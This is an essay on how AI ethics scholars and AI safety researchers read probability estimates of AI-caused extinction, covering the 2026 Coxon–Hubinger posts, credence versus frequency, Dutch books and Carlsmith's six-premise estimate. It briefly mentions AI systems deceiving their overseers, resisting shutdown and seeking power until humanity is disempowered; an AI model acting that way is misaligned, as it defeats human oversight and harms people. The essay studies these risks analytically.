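# How AI ethics and AI safety researchers misread each other's talk of probability

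## The two research communities and the number they argue over

AI safety researchers often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which they call p(doom). They work to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control, especially with AI systems more capable than today's. AI ethics scholars study the harms that AI systems and their makers cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Many of them object to p(doom) or decline to estimate it. The two groups disagree partly about AI and partly about what a person is doing when she says "10%", and it is easy to mistake one disagreement for the other.

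Few people outside the two fields followed any of this until September 2026.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he accused both companies of racing towards systems that improve themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." By the next day Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction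 debate breaks containment* (2026).

The two posts make different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe, used the word "could" and gave no percentage. His deadline is the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades. Hubinger gave his own estimate, a probability of more than one in ten that AI will kill all humans by about September 2036. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years. His claim covers a wider range of outcomes and a shorter period than Hubinger's and, like Coxon's, includes no number.

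Press reports soon confused these claims. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) changed "the end of the decade" to 2030. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) did the same, but noted that 2030 was the blogger's own interpretation. Axios described all three researchers as warning about "this decade", which moves Hubinger's deadline forward by about six years. The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed Hubinger's figure of a 10% probability within ten years to Coxon. Coxon seems to have avoided numbers even when he had room for one. In a TIME interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he spoke of "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong".

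A few years' difference in the deadline can change the estimate substantially. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and spread evenly across them, it would be about 1% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger did not say that the risk is spread evenly, so readers cannot work out his figure for 2030 from his post. Someone who expects the dangerous systems to arrive late in the period would put it far below 4.4%, and someone who thinks the next two years will be decisive would put it higher. A headline that pairs "10%" with "2030" reports a belief that neither man stated.

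Neither post was about the chatbots that people already use. Hubinger followed up by calling the risk from current models low, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans, particularly if it arises when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

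### Three ways of hearing it

Some readers took the researchers at their word. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, pointed out that people in the field had been writing about this fear since the mid-2000s, long before it could have raised any company's share price. Readers who accepted that the belief was sincere were not always charitable about it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also took Hubinger to mean what he wrote, and concluded that employees of an American company had just admitted to building a weapon of mass destruction with no intention of stopping.

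Others saw the estimates as guesswork presented as mathematics. The newsletter Big Technology called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complained that a percentage makes a prediction "seem math-based" when no mathematics supports it. The political site Talking Points Memo compared the exchange of estimates among lab employees to a late-night session in a student dormitory and asked where the figures came from.

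Many people also took the warnings as advertising. Axios reported that commentators widely treated Hubinger's post either as a public-relations blunder or as fear marketing, a few weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested. That is decent evidence that his own warning wasn't marketing, but it doesn't answer the suspicion about Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

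These readings conflict less than they seem to, since a sincere guess can still help to sell a product. Big Technology held that the belief was honest, that the number was worthless and that the whole thing was terrible marketing, because it invited politicians to halt the building of data centres. Hubinger's defenders spent much of that week showing that he was sincere, but this doesn't answer the complaint that he had no basis for the figure.

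Axios attributed the uproar to AI researchers speaking a "probabilistic dialect". Researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something that has never happened before, while people outside the lab hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. This is only a reporter's impression, but it is plausible, and it traces the misunderstanding to what listeners think such a number is for.

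### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the commentators in September were journalists and bloggers, but researchers had been having the argument for years. These researchers belong loosely to two communities with different histories.

AI ethics began with computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who examined software already in use. Typical subjects are face-recognition systems that fail more often on darker-skinned women, scoring tools that courts and employers apply to people who cannot contest the score, and the low-paid workers who label training data. Researchers can usually count or interview the people harmed. AI safety grew out of a small circle of philosophers and programmers who worried about machines more capable than people at a time when no such machine seemed near. The field now has research teams inside the largest AI companies and studies how a system might deceive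 its overseers, help somebody make a biological weapon, or resist being shut down. Most of the harms it studies have not happened, and it aims to prevent them, so it has to work with estimates.

The two communities have their own conferences, their own funders and, to a fair extent, their own vocabularies. But they overlap more than their quarrels suggest. A team that checks whether a chatbot will insult an ethnic group uses much the same methods as one that checks whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen. People on both sides want outsiders to inspect AI systems before release and distrust companies that promise to police themselves. In the thread that International Business Times quoted at length, Coxon wrote that the race to superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". An ethics scholar could have made the same complaint about unaccountable private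 power.

Many people fit neither label. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton and prominent critics of extinction probabilities, became known partly for exposing predictive software that does not work, which is standard AI ethics work. They also write about accidents and malicious use as dangers that governments should prepare for, which is close to standard AI safety. Newport doubts that current methods can lead to superintelligence, yet he wants companies to stop building agents that carry hacking tools and run for days without supervision, a change most safety researchers would welcome. The newsletter Interconnects described the probability of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing, but treated biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure as matters for serious debate.

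Doubt about the numbers does not divide neatly between the two communities either. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's own estimate of 10–20% appears in nearly every list, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". "Ethics scholar" and "safety researcher" are therefore useful names for two tendencies but poor predictors of what any one person thinks.

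### Two things a probability can be

If an urn holds 100 balls and 10 of them are red, the probability of drawing a red ball at random is 10%. Anyone can check this by counting the balls, or by drawing a ball, putting it back, and repeating this a few thousand times. The share of red draws will settle near one in ten. This sort of probability is a frequency, meaning the share of cases in a defined group in which something happens.

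Someone who says there is a 30% chance that people will land on Mars by 2050 is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. She can't get this number by counting, because there is no set of 2050s, some with a landing and some without, to draw from. One traditional way to define a credence is by the bets a person considers fair. If her credence is 0.3, she regards 30 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the landing happens and nothing otherwise. A colleague with the same information might consider 50 pence fair, and the difference need not come from a counting error.

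A credence can rest on a frequency. Someone who knows what is in the urn should have a credence of 0.1 that the next ball is red. Credences also have to obey the rules of probability: a person's credences in a landing and in no landing should add up to 1, and her credence in a landing by 2040 should not exceed her credence in one by 2050. But she can follow these rules and still be badly wrong, because the rules require only that her credences be consistent with each other.

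"There is a 10% chance of red" and "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" have the same grammar, so a listener has to work out from context whether the speaker got the number by counting.

There are ways to check credences after the fact, at least when a person states many of them. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events she called 20% likely happened. A single forecast can't show this, because either outcome is consistent with a probability of 20%. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

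A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q, so she expects to do best by stating the probability she believes.

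Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades testing expert predictions, asks forecasters to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. As Tim Harford observed in the *Financial Times* on 23 September 2026, waiting is not a satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will be dead. Tetlock is now part of a project that also asks for the probability of smaller disasters, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, in the hope that people can learn something about the risk of extinction from losses they can observe. The project's forecasters are AI systems, which estimate the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

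A forecaster often starts from a reference class, the group of past cases from which she estimates the probability of a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old smoker looks up how many such people died last year. But the smoker is also a cyclist and a resident of Glasgow, and each group has a different death rate, so the insurer has to choose among them. For advanced AI, the choice of reference class greatly changes the estimate. No past technology has wiped out humanity, but the record is much grimmer for cases in which a more capable species arrived in the territory of a less capable one. People who dispute p(doom) figures often disagree about which of these comparisons, if either, is relevant to AI.

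### What p(doom) leaves unsaid

P(doom), which began as an in-joke among AI researchers, is the probability a speaker assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The definition doesn't specify the exact outcome or the deadline, and speakers choose different ones or leave them unstated.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 1–10%, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*. He and Hubinger might both answer "10%", but they disagree widely about near-term risk. A 10% risk spread evenly from now until 2100 comes to about 1.4% for the coming ten years, while Hubinger's estimate for those ten years is more than 10%.

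The outcomes that people count as "doom" also vary widely. Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the chance of extinction "or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment", which would include a future in which everyone is alive but humans have permanently lost control. An economist on Liron Shapira's podcast put the chance of total extinction at 0.1% in one episode. In another, a couple of months later, he suggested that his figure for the collapse of civilisation would have been about 1%. His estimate therefore differs about tenfold depending on which outcome "doom" means.

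| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | Axios |
| Jacob Hilton | 1–10% | extinction | 2100 | AI Impacts |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | not stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | Axios |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 14% (mean) | extinction or permanent disempowerment | within 100 years | Sizzltek |

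Readers learn very little by ranking the entries in the second column, because people in AI safety often use "existential risk" to mean quite different things. Interconnects, which is critical of extinction estimates, gave Hubinger credit for at least being specific by writing "kill all humans".

Some warnings are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in the week he joined its board that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. To turn such a statement into a p(doom), a reader needs to know how likely he thinks the condition is to be met. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, has a p(doom) of 10% from that route. That person could truthfully answer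 "20%" or "10%", depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence arrives.

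## What AI safety researchers mean when they state a probability

When Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, he was reporting a credence, his degree of belief that this will happen. Many AI safety researchers who give such figures hold some version of the subjective Bayesian view of probability, under which a person can have a credence in any claim she understands, including one about something that has never happened. When she states her credence, she tells other people how confident her evidence, strong or weak, has made her, and they can argue with her about it.

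### Bets, choices and coherence

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, turns the betting definition of a credence into an exercise in *Bayesian Mindset*, a Cold Takes essay he drafted in 2021. He asks readers to imagine a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens. The most they would pay for the ticket marks the low end of their credence, and the least they would sell it for marks the high end. Karnofsky tried this on the question of whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would not have paid $80 for the ticket or sold it for $20, so his credence was somewhere between 20% and 80%, and he thought 50% was an acceptable starting point until he had done some research. He admits that these numbers were based on little more than intuition.

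The ticket works badly for human extinction because nobody would be left to cash it. Even a person who was certain that the world would end in 2036 would pay nothing for it. She can instead compare the likelihood of extinction with that of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. If the two seem equally likely to her, her credence in extinction is about 10%.

Credences matter to safety researchers mainly because they guide choices. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a traveller can pay $10 for insurance that refunds a $500 air fare, and she thinks there is a 1% chance she will need it. The insurance is worth 0.01 × $500 = $5 to her on average, so she shouldn't buy it. A similar calculation explains why people argue over whether p(doom) is 10% or 0.01%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.01%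 chance to 800,000. Either figure would justify some precautions, but the first would justify far more expensive ones, and a government has to decide how much to spend even if it refuses to estimate the probability.

The usual argument that credences should obey the rules of probability is that someone whose credences break them can be offered a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose Anna has a credence of 20% that it will rain tomorrow and 90% that it won't. She considers £20 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and £90 fair for one that pays £100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for £110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so Anna loses £10. If her credences had been 20% and 70%, the bookmaker would have bought the same two tickets from her for £90 and collected £100. If she has credence *p* in an event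 and *q* in its absence, she values the pair of tickets at £100 × (*p* + *q*), but the pair always pays exactly £100, so she is safe from such a loss only if *p* + *q* = 1.

Anna could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but she would still be confused. Two tickets that guarantee £100 between them are worth £100, and she has valued them at £110. The same confusion would affect her decisions that involve no bookmaker.

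Karnofsky reports a family of theorems showing, more broadly, that anyone whose choices are free of this kind of defect acts as if she were assigning probabilities and values and choosing the option with the best average result. She doesn't have to write any of it down, just as people can eat about the same number of calories each day without counting them. He adds that real people probably break these rules all the time and often do fine.

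Coherence rules out very little, though. Suppose Ben's credence in some event is 10% and Carla's is 0.01%. As long as Ben gives 90% to the event not happening and Carla gives 99.99%, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against either of them. They would be happy to bet against each other. If Carla charges Ben £1 for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, he expects to gain £9 and she expects to gain 99p.

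New evidence may not bring Ben's and Carla's credences together quickly. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, each of them multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is how much likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. If that factor is ten, Ben's odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, a credence of about 53%. Carla's go from 1:9,999 to 10:9,999, or about 0.1%, even though she and Ben have both followed the rules. An ethics scholar who asks where a safety researcher got "10%" is asking about the starting credence, which the Dutch book argument doesn't determine.

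### A finer word than "unlikely"

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many safety researchers read, defended such numbers in 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. In his example, a team of engineers studies whether people can land on Mars by 2050, finds one obstacle after another, and concludes that a landing is very unlikely. Hardly anyone would object, although the team has no formal model. But "very unlikely" also describes people reaching Pluto by 2050, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The team's leader could invent more phrases to tell these cases apart, or she could say that the chance of a Mars landing is 5%. A number is also more useful to space agencies, because "unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and they might well act differently in each case.

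Critics reply that a percentage implies more precision than anyone has. Alexander answers with research on superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Events to which they give a 23% chance happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%, so the second digit carries information. This research covers skilled forecasters answering questions with known outcomes, and it doesn't support the second digit of anyone's p(doom). But the argument from vocabulary doesn't depend on this research. Someone who accepts "AI will probably not kill us" and rejects "I'd say 5%" has to explain why only the vaguer sentence is legitimate. The argument doesn't work against someone who rejects both.

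Another complaint was that people state probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander answers that a probability is the result of a person's reasoning, whether she reasoned for hundreds of hours or for two seconds. Someone who says "seems unlikely, maybe 1%" claims no more evidence than someone who says "seems unlikely."

Alexander treats quotations of experts in the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. Alexander says that citing this figure is the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". In his view, it tells people what a well-informed person believes, and anyone who wants the arguments should read Bengio. He seems right about the kind of statement this is, but it's less convincing as a reason to move towards 20%. Climatologists are worth trusting on warming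 largely because they agree with each other, but some AI researchers' estimates are many times higher than others, so a person who cites Bengio has also chosen not to cite someone with a much lower figure.

### Equal numbers and unequal evidence

Alexander also argues that a listener can't infer from a probability how much the speaker knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and something that may not be a coin. It could be a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and somebody has arbitrarily labelled half of the outcomes "heads" without telling you which half. Your credence in heads should be 50% in all three cases, although you know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the third case. A listener who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask.

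Evidence affects the two 50% credences differently. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time and you see it land heads once. You should now be 80% confident that it favours heads, so your credence in heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After one head from the fair coin, your credence is still 50%. A listener who has heard only "50%" can't tell which of these people he is talking to. He can ask over dinner, but a newspaper reader who sees a list of p(doom) figures generally can't. This is a real weakness in Alexander's defence, because most people meet the figures in that form.

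Karnofsky writes that people who try never to be overconfident often give a 1% or 10% chance to something "just because who knows", even when it strikes them as nearly impossible. He calls these figures modesty probabilities and admits that they can confuse people. For example, two researchers could both say 10%, one because she has studied a route to catastrophe and finds it fairly plausible, and the other because she doesn't trust herself to say anything lower.

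I think Alexander goes wrong, in any version of the argument, when he moves from the coins to total ignorance.

He claims that a person who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. But if she says 50% for extinction by 2036 and also for extinction by 2100, she gives no probability to extinction between those years, a strong opinion that her ignorance doesn't justify. She might also be equally ignorant about whether AI, a pandemic or an asteroid will end humanity. Only one of them can, so giving each 50% adds up to 150%, and a bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. The mystery coin avoids this problem because somebody assigned its labels arbitrarily, which makes "heads" and "tails" interchangeable in a way that "everyone dies" and "everyone doesn't die" are not.

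His defence doesn't depend on this step, because he doesn't think anybody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker. These facts are a reason to start with a low probability and raise it by some amount, but they don't settle whether to stop at 0.01% or at 10%.

### From impeachment to extinction

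Alexander's best evidence that such numbers mean something comes from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they put the chance that a president will be impeached at 17%. Alexander argues that this number has properties that 38% lacks. It comes from a team whose forecasts are well calibrated, and other good forecasters and prediction markets arrive at similar figures. It moves with the news by amounts that most people find sensible, and an oil trader who relied on it would make more money than one who guessed. Alexander then asks readers to treat his own estimate of a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2100 in exactly the same way.

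A 20% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction isn't necessarily bad, but it lacks the evidence that supports better-tested forecasts. Nobody can check the calibration of extinction forecasts, and no trader has made money from them. Informed people don't converge on a figure, and they often disagree about whether a new AI model should raise it.

Skill at forecasting politics might still carry over to distant events. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a critique by someone sympathetic to the practice, gives three conditions for this. Forecasters must be well calibrated on near-term questions, we must know how they manage it, and in particular that their thinking tracks the causes of the events they predict, and we must have reason to think that similar causes drive the distant events. Forecasts of war come fairly close to meeting these conditions,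 because the pressures that pushed past leaders into war are likely to recur. The critic finds no comparable explanation of why the skill would extend to forecasting the arrival of superintelligence, only a hope that it will.

The critic also asks readers to imagine joining a poker game without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. A sensible person would ask what everybody was doing before assigning probabilities to her opponent's hand. The Dutch book argument assumes that she already has a complete list of the possibilities, but on this view people who forecast AI catastrophe are still working out what the possibilities are.

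The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange linked to a charitable fund called the Future Fund, illustrated this worry. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone associated with the fund had foreseen the danger to it, and he doubted that they could do better with dangers to humanity. Alexander replied with a parody about a climatologist who predicts temperatures up to 2200 but fails to predict the shooting that wounds him. The Violet Hour sides with Cowen and has the stronger argument. The climatologist has detailed models of one system, whereas people who compare every threat to humanity depend on a general sense of which possibilities to consider, and that sense failed them over FTX.

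A safety researcher can accept all this and still reply that she has to act, because waiting until the risk is better understood is also a gamble, and a bad one if a catastrophe happens first.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A probability is easier to assess when researchers show how they reached it. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The AI systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

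| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
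| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how well the future could go. His 5% therefore includes futures in which people are alive but powerless, which Hubinger's figure excludes.

The rules of coherence include multiplying conditional probabilities, so a reader who accepts all six of Carlsmith's percentages has to accept about 5% for the whole chain. If she thinks that result is wrong, she can look for the premise she disagrees with. Raising the third percentage from 40% to 80%, for example, doubles the result to about 10%. Nate Soares, another safety researcher, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5% but thought Carlsmith's number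 was much too low.

Carlsmith lists several problems with the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case a longer argument produces a smaller number. Six premises at 90% each come to 53%, and ten come to 35%. Catastrophe could also happen without all the premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%, though he conceded that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

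He also acknowledged that the figure was unstable. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he added only the new total to the report, so its readers can't tell which premises he had reassessed.

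Carlsmith published numbers because he thought they would communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and prompt more useful disagreement. He asked readers to hold the figures very lightly. Multiplying his six judgements together adds no evidence for them, but showing the calculation lets other people challenge each one, which a bare "10%" doesn't.

The Violet Hour doubts that the format shows where people disagree as well as it seems to. Several reviewers of the report objected to how Carlsmith divided up the problem, or to his whole picture of how AI would develop. If such a reviewer gives premise 3 a low probability, she appears to share his picture and to be more optimistic about one detail.

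### Keeping score

Carlsmith's report is an example of what Karnofsky calls the Bayesian mindset, the practice of writing down probabilities and values and using them to make decisions. Someone who does this says what they expect to observe if an opinion is right, gives that a probability, and separately says how much they care about each outcome. Karnofsky shows the need for this with a debate in the US House of Representatives. A Democrat says that too many Americans are suffering, and a Republican answers that more spending will take wages from future generations. A listener can't tell whether they disagree about what the spending would do or about whose welfare matters more. It would be possible to tell if both had to state the chance of, say, a recession.

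Karnofsky also hopes that numbers will make people accountable for their predictions, because anyone can score them later. He is enthusiastic about the practice but calls it an early-stage idea with a thin track record, and he thinks it is a poor fit for some people and some decisions.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues for using forecasts in policy, partly on grounds of accountability. Her *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. She argues that everyone in the debate is already forecasting. A person who calls the risk "negligible" has also made a prediction, but in a form nobody can score.

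Hickman's main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021 the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance of an invasion before 2023. It stood at 45% on 28 January and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The December forecast has a Brier score of 0.44 and the February one 0.09, while a flat "will not", read as 0%, gets the worst possible score of 1. The example illustrates well how a forecast can change with the news while commentators contradict each other, but it is weaker as evidence because she chose it knowing how it had ended.

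She also imagines how numbers could help two people who disagree about AI. The sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, and the worrier puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, goes only from 10% to 10.2%. The size of each change shows how likely each person had thought the attack was.

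The sceptic's figures are incoherent, however. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening, and catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance after it, then the chance of the attack followed by catastrophe was already one in 100,000. That is ten times her original estimate for catastrophe by any route. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, and a rise of that size, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent. The mistake doesn't weaken Hickman's argument and if anything supports it, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had gone from "negligible" to "slightly worrying".

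Forecasts of extinction can't be scored, so Hickman proposes tracking who does well on shorter-term questions about AI. She suggests that if the pace of progress consistently surprises someone, we should perhaps trust him less when he says that AI is all hype. That seems fair, but forecasts about the pace of progress mostly test Carlsmith's first premise. His estimate falls from 52% to about 5% over the third, fourth and fifth premises, which concern whether the systems would seek power and whether people would stop them. A person could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about those premises. Forecasters would need questions specifically about them, and Carlsmith's fourth premise is already close to such a question because it sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage.

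## Why ethics scholars hear a claim to knowledge

In AI ethics research, percentages usually come from counting. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They found that 79.6% of the people in one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% in another were lighter-skinned, so a program could score well on both while doing badly on darker faces. They then tested the programs on a more balanced collection that they had assembled. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

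A company that disliked this result could dispute the count, either by running the same photographs through its software and counting again or by objecting to how Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen or labelled them.

"There is a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction" looks like the same sort of statement. A scholar who has spent years on audits will want to know how many cases the speaker examined, what she counted as a failure and whether anyone else got the same result. These questions have no answers, because p(doom) is a credence. A scholar who doesn't know that, or doesn't accept that people can have meaningful credences about unprecedented events, will conclude that the speaker is claiming to have measured something when she hasn't.

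According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". A subjective Bayesian sees no conflict, because 10% is roughly how likely this outcome seems to Hinton, even though he has no method for estimating it. But someone who expects a percentage to come from a method hears the second statement as withdrawing the first.

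Comparing credences with calculated risks adds to the confusion. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that people would treat risks at that level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. He may well be right about what society should tolerate, but the 10% in the AI study is a panel's opinion, while nuclear engineers base their estimates largely on records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail.

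### Why numbers persuade strangers

The historian Theodore Porter tried to explain in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) why figures have so much authority in public life. In a small community whose members know each other, an expert can give her judgement, and her colleagues will weigh it by what they know of her. Strangers and opponents can't do that, so they want her to follow rules that would have led anybody else to the same answer. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" for this reason.

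One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. In the first half of the 20th century it adopted increasingly strict rules for comparing a project's costs with its benefits, largely because railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies kept attacking its plans. Victorian actuaries were more secure, and when Parliament wanted fixed rules for deciding whether an insurance company was sound, they resisted, insisting that the job took an experienced man's judgement.

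On Porter's account, people trust a number because they believe that rules limited what the person who calculated it could say. No such rules limited Hubinger, who could have said 5% or 30% without making a mistake in arithmetic. His "more than 10%" is the kind of insider's judgement that the actuaries defended. Colleagues who know him can weigh it, but newspaper readers get it in a form that they associate with procedures and checks. This explains the ethics scholars' complaint better than the idea that they don't understand subjective probability, since many of them understand it well and are worried about readers who don't.

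### Three ways to back up a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor are critics of this kind. They published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in July 2024 and republished it with a new preface in autumn 2026. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they accept that a person can in principle give a probability to a one-off event. Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. They are writing for the people who are given these forecasts, especially policymakers, who may not realise that extinction probabilities "are not the result of a validated model or method".

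Suppose, they write, that the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking for their evidence. They know of only three ways a forecaster can answer: by pointing to past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to price a policy. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Tetlock has argued that although Greece's possible exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, with countries leaving treaties or with forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of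 animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons can show whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

Even a long record of past cases can give an unreliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths closely follows a statistical curve. He extends the curve to the whole human population and gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. He tells readers not to take this figure very seriously. The attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and he has extended the curve by another factor of ten million. If the curve bends downwards very slightly, the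 true probability could be a thousand times lower.

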